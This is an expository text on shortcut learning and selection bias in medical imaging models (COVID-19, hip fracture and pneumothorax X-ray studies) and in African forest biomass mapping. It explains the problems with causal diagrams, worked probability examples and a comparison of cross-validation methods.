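Besides shortcuts, differences in labelling and image selection could help explain that drop. Only 264 of the 4,305 RSNA "pneumonia" images had originally carried a pneumonia label. The others showed a range of lung problems, so "pneumonia" meant something different in the Leeds data. COVIDx also left out RSNA images that were abnormal but had no opacity, which made its "normal" patients unusually easy to recognise.

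### Detectives that know nothing about disease

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to search a dataset for particular shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They suspected that contrast and sharpness, which vary with the scanner, its settings and the processing software, could act as shortcuts. Cropping an image to the lungs removes text and markers but not these two properties.

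To build a "shortcut detective", they randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital in half, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. None of the patients had a recorded finding, so the network could learn only about contrast. They trained a second kind of detective the same way, altering sharpness instead.

Each detective then had to pass two exams on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system whose infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months:

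1. On the original images, the detective should be unable to separate infected from uninfected patients, so its AUC should be near 0.5. Across five network designs, the AUCs were 0.49 to 0.56 for sharpness and 0.47 to 0.49 for contrast.
2. After the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group, the detective should separate the groups almost perfectly. The AUC was 1.00 when they altered the infected patients' images and 0.00 when they altered the others. Both values mean perfect separation, in opposite directions.

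COVID-19 can make the lungs look hazy, which might change an image's contrast. The first test rules out the possibility that this change was enough for the detectors to identify the disease. If it had been, they would also have separated the Henry Ford patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

The table gives the AUCs of one pair of certified detectives on several datasets, alongside those of two ordinary COVID-19 models that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison.

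| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx | COVID-19 model trained at Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | Not reported |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | Not reported | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV (11 hospitals in Valencia) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (many American institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

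A network that had learned nothing about COVID-19 could therefore separate COVIDx's infected and uninfected patients fairly well by sharpness alone, but not those in the three datasets at the bottom, which medical professionals had curated. Zhang and colleagues call those three datasets free of both shortcuts. That is slightly too strong, since a few AUCs differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, but the differences are no larger than in the Henry Ford data.

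The detectives' results show that a shortcut is available, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. The comparison models make such use likely, because the model trained on COVIDx was perfect on COVIDx and poor elsewhere, while the Henry Ford model did about equally well everywhere. The Henry Ford model's score of 0.78 is probably a more realistic estimate of how much a network can learn about COVID-19 from a chest X-ray.

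### The diagram and the recoverability condition

The following arrows describe an assembled dataset, with the inclusion indicator R equal to 1 for patients who entered it:

- disease → changes in the lungs → image
- source → scanner, markers and file processing → image
- disease → R ← source

Here "source" means a hospital in a particular period. R is a collider, and the dataset includes only people with R=1. This selection opens the path from image style through source and R to disease, even if infection was equally common everywhere.

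Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the study, uses the term "worst-case confounding" for the extreme case in which all the infected patients come from one dataset and all the uninfected patients from another. Part of the link between infection and the look of the images is confounding, because the period when an image was taken affects both. The older RSNA images predate the pandemic, so nobody in them could have had COVID-19. Another part is selection bias, because the hospitals that supplied infected patients were also X-raying uninfected ones, whom the collections often left out.

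As in the earlier curation story, conditioning on the image x does not block the direct arrow from disease to R, so researchers cannot recover P(y|x) from the dataset alone, however large it is. If hospital A supplies images only from infected patients, researchers receive the same images whether 20% or 60% of A's patients are infected, but the correct prediction for a new patient there is very different in the two cases.

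#### Why case-control sampling is milder

Medical researchers have long selected patients by disease in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Suppose a hospital has 100 infected patients and 900 uninfected ones, and a study includes all the infected patients and 100 of the others, chosen at random. An opacity appears in 60% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. Among patients with the opacity, 86% are infected in the study (60 of 70), compared with 40% in the hospital (60 of 150).

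This study alone does not determine P(y|x) either, but researchers can recover it if they know how much more likely the study was to include infected patients than uninfected ones. Here the factor is nine, so dividing the study's odds of 6 to 1 by nine gives odds of 2 to 3, which is the correct probability of 40%. The researchers could also work out the factor from the hospital's overall infection rate.

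The same factor applies to every image, so the odds ratio is 13.5 in both the study and the hospital. A model's AUC is also the same in both, because the study's infected and uninfected patients are each typical of their group.

In an assembled dataset, the factor depends on the source h:

odds in the dataset = true odds × k(h), where k(h) = P(R=1|infected, h) / P(R=1|uninfected, h)

When a network compares images from two sources, the two factors no longer cancel. The network can then improve its predictions on the dataset by using sharpness or a text marker to identify the source and adjusting for k(h). If a hospital supplied only infected patients, k(h) is infinite, and the odds in the dataset contain no information about the true odds at that hospital.

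#### Which outside data would be enough

If each source supplied patients both with and without COVID-19, and inclusion depended only on disease and source, researchers can correct the odds at each source separately, as in the case-control study. For this they need only the infection rate at each source.

If hospital A supplied only infected patients, knowing its infection rate is not enough to correct the dataset by reweighting, because there are no images of A's uninfected patients to give more weight to. The most obvious solution is to collect such images. According to Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both infected and uninfected patients.

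Unlabelled X-rays from consecutive patients at A would also be enough, together with the infection rate among those patients:

P(infected|x, A) = P(x|infected, A, R=1) P(infected|A) / P(x|A)

The first term comes from the dataset and the last from the consecutive X-rays. Suppose that 60% of A's infected patients have a certain opacity, 20% of all A's patients are infected, and 30% of the consecutive X-rays show the opacity. A patient with the opacity then has a 40% chance of being infected (0.6 × 0.2 / 0.3). This calculation doesn't require knowing which of the consecutive patients were infected. The same principle applies to whole images, though the probabilities are much harder to estimate.

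These repairs fail if curators also chose images by how they looked. COVIDx, for example, excluded images of abnormal lungs without opacities. Another widely used collection took its images from websites and publications, which probably favour striking cases. The diagram then needs an arrow from lung changes to R, and even the images of infected patients no longer represent infected patients in general. The safest outside data are labelled X-rays from an unselected series of patients, although a researcher with enough of those may not need the assembled dataset.

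### Does the model fail where its data came from?

In the earlier prevalence example, a model could use the hospital's mark and still give correct probabilities at both hospitals. But a model trained on an assembled dataset should give wrong probabilities even for consecutive patients at the hospitals that supplied its images. If it relies mainly on the source, it will classify almost every patient as infected at a hospital that supplied only images of infected patients.

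Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that models which depend on shortcuts tend to fail outside the hospital where researchers developed them. That fits a model that exploits a real difference in prevalence, but the diagram predicts a worse outcome for a detector trained on an assembled dataset.

Testing this prediction requires comparing predicted probabilities with actual infection rates. A lower AUC at one hospital is not enough, because the pneumonia models showed that a pooled AUC is inflated whenever a network can recognise a hospital with more disease, whether that difference is real or the curators created it. Three studies came close, but none made this exact comparison.

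Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020), in *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*, collected 447 X-rays from a hospital in Turin, including every patient with fever or respiratory symptoms who had a COVID-19 swab over 15 days. They trained a network on some of these images and images of uninfected patients from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou. It had an AUC of 0.97 on a test set from both hospitals and 0.66 on the Turin patients alone. With RSNA images instead of the Guangzhou ones, the AUCs in the preprint were 0.97 and 0.60. Cropping the images to the lungs and evening out the contrast beforehand did not prevent the inflated scores.

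This network's apparent failure at the hospital that supplied its infected patients is not clear evidence that the added images made its ranking worse, because networks trained only on Turin patients had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.72 there. The Turin images included infected and uninfected patients in their natural proportions. Infection was common in Turin and absent from the older Guangzhou data, so this experiment is closer to a real difference in prevalence than to selection on disease.

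The published size of the mixed test set is also doubtful. The paper lists equal numbers of uninfected patients from Turin and Guangzhou, so with an AUC of 0.66 on the Turin half, the overall AUC could not have exceeded 0.83. An AUC of 0.97 would require far more Guangzhou images than listed.

The COVIDx model of Zhang and colleagues provides a better test, though they did not present it as one. Pavlova and colleagues list BIMCV's archive of COVID-19 patients among the sources of COVIDx, so the model's AUC of 0.61 on BIMCV was measured on images from hospitals that had supplied some of COVIDx's infected patients. The Henry Ford model scored 0.79 on the same images, so they contained useful signs the COVIDx model had missed. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues report only AUCs, did not use a consecutive series of patients, and prepared the BIMCV test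 images differently from the COVIDx ones, which may have removed the cues the model had learned.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, trained a model mainly on X-rays from a hospital system in Minnesota. They used 2,220 images of infected patients from March to June 2020 and 36,288 images of uninfected patients from October 2016 to early March 2020, leaving out uninfected patients from the months that supplied the infected ones. They then ran the model live in 12 of the system's hospitals on consecutive patients not already known to be infected. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with more than 0.95 on public datasets whose infected and uninfected patients came from separate collections.

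The predicted failure did not appear in the live scores, however. A model that had learned to recognise X-rays taken during the pandemic would have given nearly all of these patients high scores, but the median score was 0.1 out of 1 for infected patients and 0.0 for the others. Images from the same hospitals may have looked much the same before and during the pandemic, so the network had little to tell the two periods apart. Sun and colleagues attribute the modest AUC partly to mild cases, which may show little on an X-ray, and the model did perform better on severe cases.

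## Traces of care in hip and chest X-rays

In the pneumonia and COVID-19 datasets, pooling images from several places made the hospital a clue to the disease. Ordinary care can create similar clues within one hospital system, because staff handle patients differently depending on how ill they seem, and these differences leave traces on the images.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues looked for such traces in 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients in the Mount Sinai system (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). About 3% of the X-rays had a fracture label, which a program had extracted from the radiologists' reports. The researchers also collected five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, and whether the patient reported pain or a recent fall) and 14 care variables, including the department, the scanner, the technician and the priority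 of the order.

They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and condensed the output into ten numbers. Simple models used those numbers to predict fracture, each trait and each care variable. All 20 models beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for telling the two most common scanners apart, 0.79 for whether the X-ray was ordered as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. The care variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

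### What matching does

The image model's AUC of 0.78 could have come from signs of broken bone or from traces of who the patients were and how staff had handled them. To separate these, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 X-rays with fractures in the test set and chose about the same number without fractures in four different ways:

| Choice of X-rays without fractures | AUC of the image model |
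|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and care variables | 0.52 |

The last result is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The model and the fractures were the same throughout. In their 2018 preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley and colleagues report that the model flagged 155 of the 207 fractures in the random test set and, with nearly the same threshold, 153 in the fully matched one. But its false alarms rose from 49 of 209 X-rays to 128 of 204 once the patients without fractures resembled the fracture patients in traits and care.

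Matching is a form of selection. Let z stand for a patient's traits and care variables together. Researchers decide whom to include based on both the fracture label y and z, so the diagram contains y → R ← z, much like the diagram for the assembled COVID-19 datasets. Selection created a link between the label and the source in those datasets, whereas matching is designed to cancel an existing link between the label and z. With perfect matching, half the included patients with any given z have a fracture, so z no longer predicts the label.

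The same selection factor as before shows what remains. If researchers keep every fracture, they must keep a share of the other patients equal to the odds of fracture for that z. The factor is then 1 / odds(y|z), and

odds in the matched set = odds(y|x,z) / odds(y|z) = P(x|fracture,z) / P(x|no fracture,z)

The last expression is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the image x is for a patient with a fracture than for one without, among patients with the same traits and care (z). Matching therefore replaces the probability of a fracture given the image, P(y|x), with a measure of what the image adds for someone who already knows z.

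Suppose an emergency department and an outpatient clinic each X-ray 1,000 patients on their own scanner, and 10% of the emergency patients and 1% of the clinic patients have fractures. A model that recognises only the scanner detects fractures with an AUC of 0.72. Its AUC is 0.50 in a matched set of 100 emergency patients with fractures and 100 without, plus 10 clinic patients with fractures and 10 without.

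Suppose a dark line crosses the bone in 60% of fractured hips and 5% of others, on both scanners. Seeing the line then multiplies the odds of fracture by 12. An emergency patient with the line has a 57% chance of a fracture, and a clinic patient has an 11% chance. In the matched set the chance is 92% for both, which is far too high for either patient, although the factor of 12 is still correct.

Badgeley and colleagues call the traits and care variables "confounding". An X-ray image has no effect on a fracture, just as it has none on pneumonia, so the term cannot mean bias in an estimate of that effect. The unmatched AUC of 0.78 measures how well the model ranks Mount Sinai's patients as they arrive, and the matched AUC of 0.52 measures how well it ranks patients who are alike in everything else on record. Because the two AUCs measure different things, the unmatched one is not a biased version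 of the matched one.

The 0.52 may still understate what the images add, because the AUC also compares patients with different traits and care. If those differences affect the model's score more than a fracture does, the model will rank the fracture higher in only about half of such comparisons. With ten equally common combinations of traits and care, only a tenth of the comparisons are between similar patients, so an AUC of 0.80 among similar patients would appear as 0.53 overall. Comparing each fracture only with its own matched X-ray would avoid this problem. Adding the image to a model that used the traits and care variables raised its AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, which is some evidence that the images did add information. However, that gain seems to conflict with the finding that the image added nothing to the care variables alone.

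Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on a hip-fracture model from Adelaide, whose AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. Fewer variables were available for matching there, so the test was easier to pass. But the Adelaide model also had better information about the bone, because its developers had twice as many training images, cropped them to the hip joint and kept them at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model had only ten numbers per X-ray, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin crack could easily have been lost in that summary, so the model's dependence on traces of care need not reflect a tendency to learn shortcuts.

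### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor reading a hip X-ray often knows that the patient fell and came through the emergency department, and that the X-ray was ordered as a priority. If the model has already used traces of these facts, the doctor may count them twice.

In the two-scanner example, 5.5% of all patients have a fracture. Suppose a model uses both the line and the scanner. For an emergency patient with the line, it correctly gives 57%. A doctor who thinks the model uses only the bone will attribute the whole rise from 5.5% to 57% to the line, and so will think the line multiplies the odds by about 23 instead of 12. Applying that factor to the emergency department's own rate of 10% gives 72%. For a clinic patient with the line, the model correctly gives 11%, but the doctor's calculation gives only 2%. The doctor would then be too ready to dismiss a possible fracture, having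 counted the clinic's low rate twice.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with *naive Bayes*, a method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. They used it to combine the image model's prediction with the other variables, and compared it with a model trained on everything together:

| Other variables | Without the image | Combined as if independent | Trained together |
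|---|---|---|---|
| Patient traits | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient traits and care variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Double counting caused statistically significant but small losses in AUC, and the image model still helped. However, AUC measures only ranking, whereas double counting mainly distorts probabilities, as with the clinic patient. The simulation also didn't include doctors, who might discount a model's advice or misread it in other ways.

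The harm depends on how the hospital uses the model. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a model acting on its own can benefit from patient traits and care variables, whether or not anyone knows it is using them. This is true only while the links between those variables and the outcome stay the same. If the emergency department bought a new scanner, a model that had learned to recognise the old one could start to underestimate the risk there, and nobody would know why. For a model that advises a doctor, they prefer to supply the variables openly, so that the model can show how much of a prediction comes from the image. Ideally the doctor would see the likelihood ratio, which they can safely combine with what they already know.

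### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain, and then labelled drains in the test set. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without them.

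Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, but the share may be lower. It is 63% (1,692 of 2,665) in the manual annotations that Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. That figure would fit the overall AUC better if both groups were compared with the same healthy patients. Either way, most of the positive images showed patients whose doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the overall AUC gave most weight to the patients who least needed the model.

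Pneumothorax can lead to a diagnosis and then a chest drain, which appears in the image, so the label affects a shortcut feature. This path is missing among patients still waiting for a diagnosis, because none of them has received a drain for the condition. The source population is everyone the hospital X-rays, and the target population is its untreated patients. A selection node therefore points to the drain, even though both populations may be at the same hospital on the same day.

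The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove reliance on drains, because models generally do worse on subtle cases and, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge, small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see. They found that the Adelaide hip model detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones, although matching had not affected its AUC. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. It found that models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, and the difficulty of seeing small pneumothoraces can't explain higher scores in patients who have none.

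Newer models show the same pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match medical images with text. Five did better on pneumothoraces with drains, and the sixth had performed no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset. Pedersen and colleagues added a classifier to one of the six and found a much smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. But a program had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the researchers inspected had a drain the program missed. Such errors make the AUCs for the two groups less reliable.

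The AUC of 0.77 is also an uncertain estimate of how well a model would perform on untreated patients. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, so the patients without drains in the dataset probably have milder cases than new arrivals do. A model might therefore do better on new arrivals than 0.77 suggests. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also notes that some positive labels in the NIH data belong to images taken after treatment, which makes the estimate less certain still. The most direct test would use X-rays taken before treatment.

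#### Two attempts at a remedy

Kina and Petersen (*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, 2026) adjusted a model's scores without retraining it. In their training data, 75% of images with a pneumothorax showed a chest drain, and 75% of images without a pneumothorax showed no drain. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images with both a pneumothorax and a drain or with neither, but 0.23 on images with only one of the two. They then recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, and both AUCs became 0.73.

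This recalibration divides out each group's odds of disease, as matching does, but it changes the predictions instead of the test set. It would help untreated patients less than the rise in AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 suggests. That AUC was computed on the disagreeing images, which show either a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax, so it compares patients who have drains with patients who don't. If nobody has a drain, the same recalibration applies to everyone, so it could correct the probabilities and the threshold but not the ranking.

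In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled the 2,557 test cases. The model's AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without drains. For tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form that pushes the chest organs to one side, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without drains.

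These results are plausible, because a model that can detect the trapped air clearly gains little from using the drain. They show that a model can avoid the gap, but not that the extra labels caused this, because Seah and colleagues did not test a similar model trained without those labels. The test images came from the same population as the training images. Nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it.

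### Predicting disease with the lungs covered

Researchers already suspected drains and scanners as traces, but *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) used a method that does not require naming the trace in advance. The researchers trained networks to detect five conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. Some networks received whole images, while others received only the lungs or only the area outside them. Because the outline of a covered lung can reveal disease, the researchers also tried covering the lungs with a plain rectangle.

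Networks trained and tested with the rectangle over the lungs had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. Models given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 and 0.72, so the covered images contained other clues too. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs covered found only 2 of 35 instances of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

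Most of what these networks had learned did not carry over to other data. The networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63 on whole images from the NIH dataset. This is consistent with the networks relying on clues specific to PadChest, though a network that has never seen lungs might also do badly on images that include them.

Success on covered images, like the shortcut detectives' scores, shows that clues are available but not that ordinary networks use them. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on whole images. These networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. That is closer to evidence that they rely on such clues, although both kinds of image were unlike anything in training. A cleaner test would change a single object, as the text swap did for the COVID-19 detectors.

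One object they identified was a pacemaker. A map of the image regions that raised the model's score for an enlarged heart highlighted both the pacemaker and the heart. Sourget and colleagues say that pacemakers and enlarged hearts are correlated but neither causes the other. Heart disease is the likely common cause, since it can both enlarge the heart and lead doctors to fit a pacemaker.

A pacemaker is a trace of treatment, like a drain, but it usually stays in place for years, so it may still be a useful clue in a new X-ray at the same hospital. The main danger is that a doctor who knows about the pacemaker counts it twice, once directly and once through the model's prediction, as with the care variables in the hip study.

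### Do the hip and drain cases really differ?

The hip and pneumothorax models have different problems, but nobody could tell this from the drops in AUC alone. The hip model's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52 when the scanner and other variables no longer helped prediction, and the pneumothorax model's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.77 when pneumothoraces with drains were excluded.

The hip and chest cases differ only partly in their causal structure. The drain is an effect of the pneumothorax, while the scanner and the fracture can share a cause, such as a fall. But a broken hip can also cause pain and difficulty walking, which may lead a doctor to mark the order as a priority. The priority is then an effect of the fracture, much as the drain is an effect of the pneumothorax.

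The hip and pneumothorax models differ in whether their diagrams need a selection node. In the hip case, staff decide on the department, scanner and priority before the X-ray, and they will do the same for the next patient. If the hip model stays at Mount Sinai and nothing there changes, its diagram needs no selection node, and P(y|x) remains correct. The pneumothorax model's diagram needs one as soon as doctors use the model for its main purpose, because undiagnosed patients have not yet had the treatment.

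The two models therefore need different remedies. The hip model's users need to know how much the image adds to what they already know, and supplying the care variables explicitly can help with that. For the pneumothorax model, supplying the drain's status would not help rank untreated patients, because none of them has a drain. That model needs training and test images from before treatment, or enough detail to recognise the air itself.

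A change in hospital routine could make the hip problem like the drain problem. If Mount Sinai began to X-ray every patient on the same type of scanner and at the same priority, scanner type and priority would no longer distinguish patients with fractures from the rest, and the model would have to detect fractures from the bone itself.

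## Forest biomass maps in central Africa

Forest plots a kilometre apart tend to share soil, climate and history, so they are less independent of each other than pneumonia patients usually are. A model can therefore look accurate simply because its test plots are close to its training plots.

Researchers estimate how much carbon forests store using maps of aboveground biomass, the mass of living trees excluding their roots. Field crews can measure only a tiny part of a tropical forest, so mapmakers train a model to predict biomass from satellite and environmental data, then apply it everywhere. Two well-known maps of the tropics had good reported accuracy but show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, blame the way mapmakers test their models.

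Their field data came from logging companies, whose crews had measured 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots across five countries. The plots usually lay along parallel lines 2 to 3 km apart, inside the companies' logging concessions (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020, *A map of African humid tropical forest aboveground biomass*). The researchers averaged the plots within each square kilometre. They dropped squares with fewer than three plots, thin tree cover, or signs of recent clearing or fire, which left 28,225 squares averaging 296 tonnes of biomass per hectare.

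They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 36 predictors. Nine came from MODIS, a satellite instrument that measures reflected light, and the other 27 described climate, terrain and soil.

### Random and spatial cross-validation

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into groups called folds, train the model on all but one fold, and test it on the remaining one, repeating this until every fold has been the test set. Ploton and colleagues did this in two ways. For random cross-validation, they assigned squares to ten folds by chance. For spatial cross-validation, they grouped neighbouring squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and withheld one cluster at a time.

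| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 (19%) |
| Spatial, 44 folds | 0.14 | 77.5 (26%) |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 (28%) |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no relation. In the spatial test, the model was barely better than a rule that used none of the 36 predictors. Errors in the field measurements can't easily explain the gap, because both tests used the same measurements.

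The short distance between training and test squares better explains the model's performance under random cross-validation. Biomass in one square was correlated with biomass in others up to about 120 km away, and a typical test square had many training squares within a few kilometres. The model had therefore already been trained on the biomass of very similar forest.

A third test varied this distance directly. The researchers predicted one square at a time, after removing every training square within a chosen radius. R² fell from 0.50 with no radius to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. Removing neighbours can also remove the only examples of a particular climate, which would itself make prediction harder, so the researchers used only test squares whose conditions stayed within the range of the remaining training data. They describe no such safeguard for the test with 44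 clusters.

### Three explanations for the low score

The low spatial score shows that the model predicts poorly far from its training plots, but it doesn't show why. At least three explanations are possible. In the diagrams below, R is 1 for squares with field plots, and S is a selection node.

| Explanation | Diagram | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorises location | predictors ← location → unrecorded conditions → biomass | A model that knows only the coordinates does equally well at every distance |
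| Companies chose forest with more biomass | climate → biomass → R | The model overestimates similar forest just outside the concessions |
| The relation between imagery and biomass differs by region | climate → biomass → satellite image ← S | The predictors work far from the training plots within a region, but not in other regions |

The first explanation has the best support. Ploton and colleagues trained a second random forest on only each square's coordinates. It performed about as well as the full model, and its accuracy fell in much the same way as the radius grew. They also predicted the coordinates from the 36 predictors, with a typical error of about 25 km. The predictors therefore indicated each square's approximate location, much as a mark on an X-ray indicated the hospital, and the model could use that location to infer biomass from nearby plots.

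The success of the coordinates model proves little on its own, because climate varies smoothly across a region and coordinates could be a proxy for a real effect of climate. But a real and general effect should still improve predictions 100 km away, where coordinates are useless, and at that distance the full model did no better than predicting the training average. MODIS data may add so little because the signal stops responding to biomass above about 100 tonnes per hectare, a third of the average in these forests. The researchers caution that other ways of using MODIS, such as following seasonal changes, might work better.

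Concessions are also not placed at random. In *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin*, Sagang, Dalagnol and colleagues (2026) note that they typically lie in areas rich in large, harvestable trees. This puts an arrow from biomass to R, so by the earlier recoverability rule the concession data alone can't give P(y|x) for the whole forest. However, this can't easily explain the low spatial score, because the test squares were in concessions too. Neither kind of cross-validation can detect a bias that affects training and test squares alike.

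The size of this bias is uncertain. Sagang and colleagues found about 10% more carbon per hectare in concessions than under other land uses, but some of that difference comes from farming and clearing outside the concessions. A fair comparison would use undisturbed forest on both sides of a concession's boundary. The companies' inventories average 134.3 tonnes of carbon per hectare, almost the same as the 134.1 in Sagang and colleagues' map of the whole region. Selection may therefore have changed the average very little, though it could still distort predictions for particular kinds of forest.

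The third explanation is a failure of transport, and results from another model seem to be an example. *Transferable Above-Ground Biomass (AGB) Estimation Model from Multi-Sensor Data* (2026) reports that a model trained on many regions had an R² of 0.11 when it was tested against independent regional inventories, and 0.82 after calibration with local field plots. The relation between imagery and biomass may have differed in the inventoried regions. But calibration with local plots also lets a model reproduce biomass values measured nearby, so the improvement alone can't distinguish the first explanation from the third.

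The test with a varying radius is evidence against regional differences as the main cause. At a radius of 50 km, most of the accuracy was lost even though the training data usually still included plots from the same region. For regional differences to explain this loss, the relation would have to change every few tens of kilometres, and at that scale they are almost the same explanation as unrecorded local conditions.

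One known regional difference could not have lowered the score. Trees of the same diameter grow taller in some places than in others, but the field dataset estimated every tree's height with one formula for the whole of central Africa. The biomass figures therefore don't reflect these differences in height and are wrong at some sites. No form of cross-validation on the same data would reveal these errors.

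### The case for a probability sample

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject the remedy in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as a summary of its errors over every square in the mapped area. The sound way to estimate it is from a *probability sample*, in which every square has some chance of selection and researchers know that chance for the squares they select.

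Some of the selected squares will be next to training plots and others far away, in about the same proportions as in the whole map, so researchers do not need to keep test squares away from training squares. In selection theory terms, they know the probability that R=1 for each test square, so they can correct for unequal chances of selection by weighting.

Wadoux and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 training points, trained a random forest, and compared several estimates of its error with the real error. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts of the training points.

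A separate probability sample gave the right error on average for every layout of the training points. Random cross-validation was nearly right when the points formed a regular grid or were scattered at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both forms of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error for every layout. They withheld large areas, so they tested the model mainly on conditions unlike those in its training data, whereas most squares of a well-sampled map have training points nearby.

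The plots in central Africa most resemble the clustered layout, where both kinds of cross-validation were wrong. By analogy, a map of that region might have an R² between 0.14 and 0.53, or lower if much of the map is more than 100 km from any plot.

The experiment supports the argument about sampling, but the size of its errors may not apply to biomass measured in the field. Mapmakers had produced the "true" Amazon map from satellite and environmental data, so predictors of the same kind were bound to be informative about it. Ploton and colleagues found that such predictors provide very little information about field measurements.

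### The mapped region or somewhere new

The two groups disagree partly because they want to measure different things. Wadoux and colleagues want to know how accurate a finished map is. Ploton and colleagues also want to know whether the model has learned a relation that holds away from its training plots. Wadoux and colleagues complain that nobody has defined how "validating a mapping model" differs from validating a map. Two later papers separate these tasks. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) distinguishes a map's accuracy over a stated area from a model's value beyond that map, and *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) recommends its findings for judging models but not necessarily maps.

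A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a forest has many districts. Half average 200 tonnes of biomass per hectare and half average 400, for reasons nobody recorded. Each plot is 50 tonnes per hectare above or below its district's average. Each district has a recognisable tint in satellite images, but the tint is unrelated to biomass. Researchers choose a fifth of the districts at random and measure many plots in each.

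A model can learn the average that goes with each tint it has seen. Suppose it predicts 300 tonnes for any other tint.

| Where the model predicts | R² | Test that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured plots in the measured districts | 0.80 | Random cross-validation |
| The whole forest | 0.16 | Probability sample of the forest |
| A new district | 0 | Spatial cross-validation by district |

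All three figures are correct. A company filling gaps between its own plots needs the first, a government reporting its total forest carbon needs the second, and anyone applying the model to another forest needs the third.

Most real maps fall between these cases. In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon experiment and added two situations, one where the training points missed part of the area and one where the model had to predict for a separate region. They recommend choosing folds to match the map's purpose. Researchers first measure how far the map's squares lie from their nearest training points, then form folds so that test points lie at similar distances from the remaining training points.

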